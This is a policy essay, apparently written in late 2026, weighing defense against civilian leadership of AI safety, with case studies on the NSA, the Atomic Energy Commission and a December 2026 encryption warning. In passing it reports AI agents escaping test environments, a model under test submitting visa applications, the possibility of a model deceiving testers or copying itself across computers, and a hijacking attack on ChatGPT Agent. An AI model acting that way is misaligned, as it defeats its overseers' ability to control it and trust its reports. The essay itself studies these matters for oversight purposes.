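Defenders of the strategy can go beyond the slogan "speed wins" and argue that falling behind in AI could cost far more lives than a faulty system would. The largest harm the Pentagon exists to prevent is a major war, and an enemy who expects to win is more likely to start one. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, expects AI to give them "decision superiority", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If China fields such systems first, American restraint will not have kept dangerous AI out of war.

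Delay also creates safety risks. Newer models are often more reliable than the ones they replace, and staff without an approved tool may use an unapproved one. Engineers also learn about a system's faults by watching people use it. A department that starts early can make small mistakes while the systems are still weak, rather than large ones after it has come to depend on them. Hegseth makes this point in his memo when he calls for "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement".

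This is a strong argument for software that drafts memos or schedules repairs. Its failures are frequent, noticeable and minor, so using it is a good way to learn. The argument is much weaker for irreversible decisions. If troops had boarded the Chinese ship and someone had opened fire, the lesson would have come too late to prevent the harm.

The strategy mostly ignores this difference. Its seven priority projects range from AI agents for office work to agents that help manage a battle, including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. All seven have the same six-month deadline for a first demonstration and report on their speed every month. Congress asked the Pentagon to match its assessments of AI to the risk of each use, but that work is not due until 2027.

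The argument about China is also incomplete, because it is a reason to have better AI than China, which does not always mean having it sooner. As Danzig pointed out in 2018, deterrence cannot stop software from malfunctioning, and a military that fields an unreliable system gives its rival an opportunity. In the case of the ship, the system mainly brought the United States closer to a confrontation it did not want.

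### Where the restraint came from

The Pentagon's early attention led to some caution. Directive 3000.09 created a review that still exists, and the 2020 principles remain in force. Even NSPM-11 calls for controllable systems, in language that borrows a good deal from earlier policies. No one can know how many risky projects the earlier policies discouraged, or how much faster the department would have moved without them.

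But the caution depended heavily on who was in charge, which suggests that the institution itself had not absorbed it. The Pentagon had adopted its AI rules mostly through directives, memos and plans, which a new secretary could override with another memo. Career staff had little power to resist, and the responsible AI office had only three of them.

In 2026 most of the pressure for restraint came from outside the department. Legislators demanded assessments of models and reports on waivers, a company refused to drop its limits, a judge blocked part of the government's response, and auditors counted vacant posts. Inside the department, a few senior officers urged caution, and some unnamed officials checked the evidence about a ship while there was still time to act on it.

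Noticing a danger also gave the Pentagon a reason to build the dangerous technology, because officials who believe AI could cause a catastrophe also tend to believe it could win a war. In 2016, the Defense Science Board had urged the Pentagon to build autonomous systems. Michael's concern about cyber weapons could likewise lead to a larger American arsenal, or to tighter controls on companies.

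## Should defense or civilian bodies lead?

Neither defense nor civilian bodies have a clear claim to lead based on the historical record. The Pentagon addressed faulty weapons early, civilian bodies were usually first to address loss of control, and in 2026 most of the restraint on military AI came from outside the Pentagon. The choice therefore depends on what each can do now and how their other duties might distort their judgment.

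Leading also involves several jobs. Someone has to test new models, receive reports when a model misbehaves, warn the people at risk, write rules and manage emergencies. The best agency for one of these jobs could be a bad choice for another.

### What defense agencies can offer

Some tests of AI models require classified knowledge. To find out whether a model can explain how to build a nuclear weapon, testers have to know the right answer, which is classified. Without cleared staff, a civilian laboratory could only judge whether the model's answer sounded plausible. The NSA has a similar advantage in testing a model's hacking ability, because it knows which attacks work against well-defended networks and which ones foreign spies already use.

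In 2024 specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting. They later helped the company build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as a student's homework, and in early tests the filter sorted 96% of conversations correctly. But these specialists work for the Energy Department, so their success supports the case for security clearances more than the case for putting the Pentagon in charge.

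Defense and intelligence agencies also have buildings secured against foreign spies, which matters if testers hold a copy of a model that can break into networks. They have far more money than the Commerce Department's testing center, and they can often act faster. Civilian agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before adopting it, but American law exempts military functions from those steps.

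Defense bodies' experience with rare disasters would help most in an emergency. Military staffs rehearse who gives orders when communications fail or a leader is missing. They did not foresee advanced AI any better than civilians did, but if a model had copied itself onto thousands of computers, practice at making decisions within hours would matter more than foresight. Civilian emergency managers rehearse too, but mostly for storms and epidemics, which do not deliberately adapt to the response as an AI might.

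A civilian agency could acquire most of these advantages. Congress could give it more money, and the Pentagon could lend it cleared staff and secure rooms. Speed is harder to transfer because defense bodies gain some of it by skipping public comment, which is part of what critics of a defense lead object to.

### Agencies that both use and restrain a technology

A defense agency that led on AI safety would be judging a technology it also wants to use. The NSA has had a similar conflict for decades. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so a flaw in widely used software both threatens the communications it protects and gives it a way into the ones it targets.

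The NSA's record is mixed. In the 1970s it advised on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for civilian use, and changed part of the design without explaining why. Many outsiders suspected it had added a secret way to break the cipher. Around 1990 academic cryptographers discovered a powerful method of attack and found that the changes had protected the cipher against it. But the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

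Later episodes look worse. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, and cryptographers soon showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it might be able to predict its output. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after documents from the former contractor Edward Snowden made a deliberate back door seem likely. The NSA also kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could exploit it. Hackers obtained the tool the agency used to exploit the flaw and published it in April 2017. The following month, other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

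The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process is tilted toward secrecy.

The NSA would face a similar choice over a model that was unusually good at hacking. It could ask the developer to hold the model back or to give the agency early access, and rivalry with China would be a reason to prefer early access. Outsiders would struggle to find out which it chose. DiMolfetta reports that when the agency's deputy director discussed the voluntary testing program in August, he did not say which companies were taking part.

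As a user of AI, the Pentagon has a reason to care about safety, because soldiers depend on their equipment. But that gives it little reason to worry about a model it hasn't bought.

### Khlaaf and West on risk thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the rush to put AI into military systems is lowering the safety standards engineers have long had to meet.

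The engineer Chauncey Starr worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of nuclear risk. He argued that engineers can estimate how often a system will fail and how many people it will kill, but that deciding how much of that risk is acceptable is a political choice, which engineers have no special right to make in a democracy. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people already accept in ordinary life, and a far lower target for designers.

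Starr proposed such limits during a nuclear arms race, so Khlaaf and West reject competition with China as a reason to do without them. No government has set a comparable limit for AI. In their view, AI companies and organizations concerned with existential risk have filled the gap, partly by redefining terms such as "safety." Safety engineers use the word to mean that a system does not harm people or its surroundings, but in AI it often means alignment. A targeting model could do well on alignment tests and still misidentify buses as missile launchers far too often.

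Khlaaf and West add that military standards influence civilian ones, so a lower safety threshold for weapons could spread to hospitals and power grids. They also think a lower threshold would weaken the military itself, because adversaries would exploit unreliable systems.

The best argument against a fixed risk threshold in war is that the alternatives may be worse. If a reactor is too dangerous, a country can get its electricity another way, but a ship's crew under missile attack may have to choose between software that makes mistakes and exhausted sailors who make more. The Pentagon's safety standard already allows for such choices by letting officials accept a serious risk if someone senior enough signs for it.

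Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a benchmark because AI fails differently and less predictably than humans do. Their objection to comparing averages is sound, but evaluators still need to compare the software with whatever the crew would use instead.

Events since they wrote mostly support them. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treated testing as a possible obstacle to speed and did not name an acceptable rate of failure. But they are not really arguing for a civilian lead. They mainly blame technologists for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and a civilian agency could leave that decision to companies just as easily.

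### Securitization theory

Critics of a defense lead also draw on securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security*. The three focused more on what happens when leaders call something a threat than on whether the threat is real. Someone with authority declares that something valuable, usually the nation, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures it would otherwise resist, such as secrecy, emergency orders or limits on rights. Wæver generally preferred to move problems back into ordinary politics, where people can argue about trade-offs and change their minds.

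The US government has already taken measures of this kind. In June 2026 it kept two leading models offline for 18 days. The Pentagon also applied a label meant for hostile suppliers to Anthropic during a contract dispute.

The theory does not determine which danger leaders will treat as the emergency. If they say that the nation's survival depends on beating China, caution starts to look like a threat. Truthdig's opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the Trump administration can oppose slowing AI down because it treats American primacy as a matter of national security. A military put in charge because it can act decisively might therefore use that ability to speed AI up.

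Some threats do justify unusual powers, however. The political theorist Rita Floyd argues in *The Morality of Security* (2019) that securitization can be just if the threat is real and the response is proportionate. An AI model spreading across the internet by itself could meet that standard. Officials might keep the powers after the threat has passed, so any emergency law should have an expiry date and let courts review its use.

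Ordinary legislation can also grant strong powers. The European Commission's power to withdraw a dangerous model, for example, comes from a law that legislators debated for three years.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

After the Second World War, Congress argued over who should control atomic energy. An early bill would have let serving officers run the new agency. Many scientists from the Manhattan Project campaigned against it, and in 1946 Congress gave control to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians.

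Civilian control did not prevent a conflict of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also had to encourage private companies to build reactors while licensing those reactors for safety. In 1956 its panel of reactor experts said there was not enough information to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit could operate without danger to the public. The AEC initially withheld the panel's report and issued a construction permit anyway. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt. In the mid-1960s the AEC also had experts update a study of the worst possible reactor accident, and kept the alarming results from the public until 1973.

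Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and weapons.

The split only partly helped. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulators. Congress did not extend the new regulatory commission's authority to the weapons plants, where the Energy Department continued to supervise itself. In 1989 federal agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over environmental crimes. Congress had created a board to oversee the plants in 1988, but it could only make recommendations.

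The Atomic Energy Commission, often cited as a warning against letting the military police its own technology, was a civilian agency. Congress split it up to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. By that standard, the Commerce Department is also an awkward home for AI safety, because its main purpose is to help American business and it promotes exports of American AI. Britain's science department has a similar problem, since it is responsible for both the AI Security Institute and the growth of the AI industry.

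The analogy between nuclear technology and AI fails in several ways. The government invented nuclear technology, owned the fuel and employed most of the experts, so in 1974 Congress had a large regulatory staff to separate from the rest of the Atomic Energy Commission. With AI, private companies build the most capable models and know the most about them. Inspectors can also count reactors, which are fixed in place, whereas anyone who steals a model can copy it in hours. Engineers can use physics to predict much of what a reactor will do, but they have no equivalent theory for neural networks.

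American agencies today have the same conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had. The largest difference is that the AEC could refuse a license, which they cannot do.

### The American arrangement in late 2026

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation still tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its best-documented success, small but useful, came in 2025, when its staff found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and the center then published an account of the work. A small civilian team can therefore find serious faults and tell the public about them.

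Since June, the NSA has decided which models need closer attention for their hacking abilities, in consultation with Commerce. Other officials have been involved informally. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. By August, lawmakers were calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

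The executive order on "super intelligence" that Trump signed on September 29 is mainly about vocabulary. It makes "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in general (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Because the term now covers even a spam filter in official documents, readers can't tell from its use whether an agency is preparing for machines that far exceed human experts.

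The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed the same day has more substance. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- a separate team inside the company that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

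This is a sensible structure, similar to how banks manage financial risk. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and according to Stan it has no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

The AI task force that Trump announced in October first met officially on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The president's science advisers will report to it on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The last topic includes something close to loss of control, and the White House has asked civilian scientists to study it.

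Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs the task force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair, will build the system through which AI companies warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The group had already told companies that it would not tolerate delays in reporting. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this warning was prompted by a minor incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications.

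Michael is a questionable choice. His department is one of the companies' biggest potential customers and is still in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and he has led its campaign to adopt AI faster. A company might hesitate to tell him that its model had deceived its testers.

In the 1970s, the Federal Aviation Administration wanted pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots feared punishment. In 1976 it gave NASA the job of collecting the reports. NASA had no power over pilots and removed their names. An AI reporting system could work the same way if a neutral civilian agency received the reports and passed urgent ones to the Pentagon.

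Andrew Ferguson, the vice chair with the clearest power over companies, is a civilian. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments, according to Stan.

Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. Clayton used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a self-regulatory body for stockbrokers. That body has authority because the law requires most brokers to join it and lets the commission overrule it. Without such a law, companies could leave an AI version whenever they found its rules inconvenient.

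### The encryption warning of December 2026

The first big test of this arrangement was cryptography. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can watch. They rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied together. Anyone who found a shortcut could read private messages or forge digital signatures.

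In the second half of 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics now in use while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement, the companies said they promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They did not say which agency they told first. Neither company has cited a law that required it to tell anyone.

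On December 2, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, disclosed that AI companies had found problems in "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods. The NSA's guidance told them to list the algorithms they use, remove unapproved ones and plan for equipment they cannot update.

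NIST is responsible for civilian encryption standards, but it did not sign the announcement. The next day NIST (2026) published its own statement, saying it had assessed some recent research and remained confident in its standards. The research it assessed was not the secret findings but a set of papers Anthropic had published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards.

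Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, responded by telling organizations with sensitive data to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster and most others to take a measured approach (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, but its job is to advise the public, which may be why its advice was easier to follow than the NSA's.

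### What the division of labor achieved

The private part of the process seems to have worked. Two competing companies reported their findings, neither published a method of attack, and there is no public sign that anyone has used one. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to upgrade on December 2. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own upgrades forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

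The solution came from the civilian side. In 2016 NIST opened a public contest for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, which may one day break many current methods. Anyone could attack the entries, and in 2022 two academics in Belgium broke a late candidate in about an hour on a single processor core, before it could become a standard. NIST published the first winners in 2024, and the NSA now tells the operators of secret networks to use them. The new findings do not affect the winners, which rely on different mathematics.

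The public warning was less successful. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA's own notice described "a significant threat", and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the calmer joint statement. Nobody clearly explained that both could be true. A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, which matters much more for military secrets than for most people's shopping.

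Without details, readers had to guess. Otto linked the NSA's notice to Anthropic's lattice papers, which raise questions about the newer standards. A network manager who made the same connection might have delayed the upgrade that the NSA was recommending. The companies did not say that the two discoveries were unrelated until December 5. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts were telling businesses that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that they should upgrade anyway.

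Soghoian argues that NIST should speak for the government on civilian encryption and that officials should brief outside cryptographers and let them talk. NIST would probably be more believable than the NSA, given the NSA's history with the random-number generator. The government might reasonably have refused to name the weak algorithms for a while, since even naming them could have shown attackers where to look, but it could still have let NIST say on the first day which standards were safe.

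The NSA's role in what followed is more troubling. Citing Reuters, Soghoian writes that the agency had already made the labs shut down AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for future work. A short pause might have been prudent, but the president's June order gives the NSA no power to license AI research, and it is unclear what authority the agency used. Securitization theorists worry about exceptional measures like this. The shutdown could also backfire because, as the companies point out, slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

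The NSA also has a long-standing conflict of interest. It may be able to read messages that foreign governments think are secure, which would give it a reason to keep the details hidden for longer. Nothing public suggests that it has done so, and its call for everyone on sensitive networks to upgrade quickly shows that it put protecting American systems first in this case.

### Three designs

The three main options are for a defense or intelligence agency to lead, for a civilian agency to lead with security staff inside it, and for several departments to share control.

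| | Defense lead | Civilian lead with security staff | Joint body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on weapons, spying and hacking, weaker on alignment | Strong on AI models if it can afford the researchers | Widest range, if members send good people |
| Accountability | Clear chain of command, but outsiders see little | One department answers to legislators and courts | Members can blame one another unless the law names a chair |
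| Openness | Low | High, apart from classified results | Limited by the most secretive member |
| Incentive to race | Strong, because of foreign rivals | Moderate, because it wants domestic industry to grow | Depends on who chairs it |

A civilian agency with security staff is the most promising choice to lead testing of commercial models. Most of those who need the results, such as hospitals, banks and foreign governments, do not have American security clearances. A civilian agency can publish what it finds, as Commerce did with ChatGPT Agent, and send the few tests that require weapons secrets to specialists. Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest existing example.

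A civilian agency can lack the money to compete for researchers, which is a problem at the American center. It can also be too friendly to industry, as the AEC was, though Congress could deal with that by making the agency independent of the department that promotes AI.

The Pentagon should still lead on its own weapons because it has the engineers and test ranges and is responsible when something goes wrong. After its behavior in 2026, however, it should not be the only judge of whether those weapons are safe. An outside board like the one for nuclear weapons plants would help, preferably with the power to delay a system as well as criticize it.

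A joint body makes the most sense in an emergency, when no department has all the powers it needs. The current task force has the right mix of people but no legal authority or budget. A better model is the committee that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies for security risks. The treasury secretary chairs it, the Pentagon is a member, the law sets deadlines for its reviews, and the president can block a deal.

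If such a committee had handled the encryption findings, its chair could have made sure NIST took part in the first announcement. The committee would have needed authority from Congress to order a company to stop its research.
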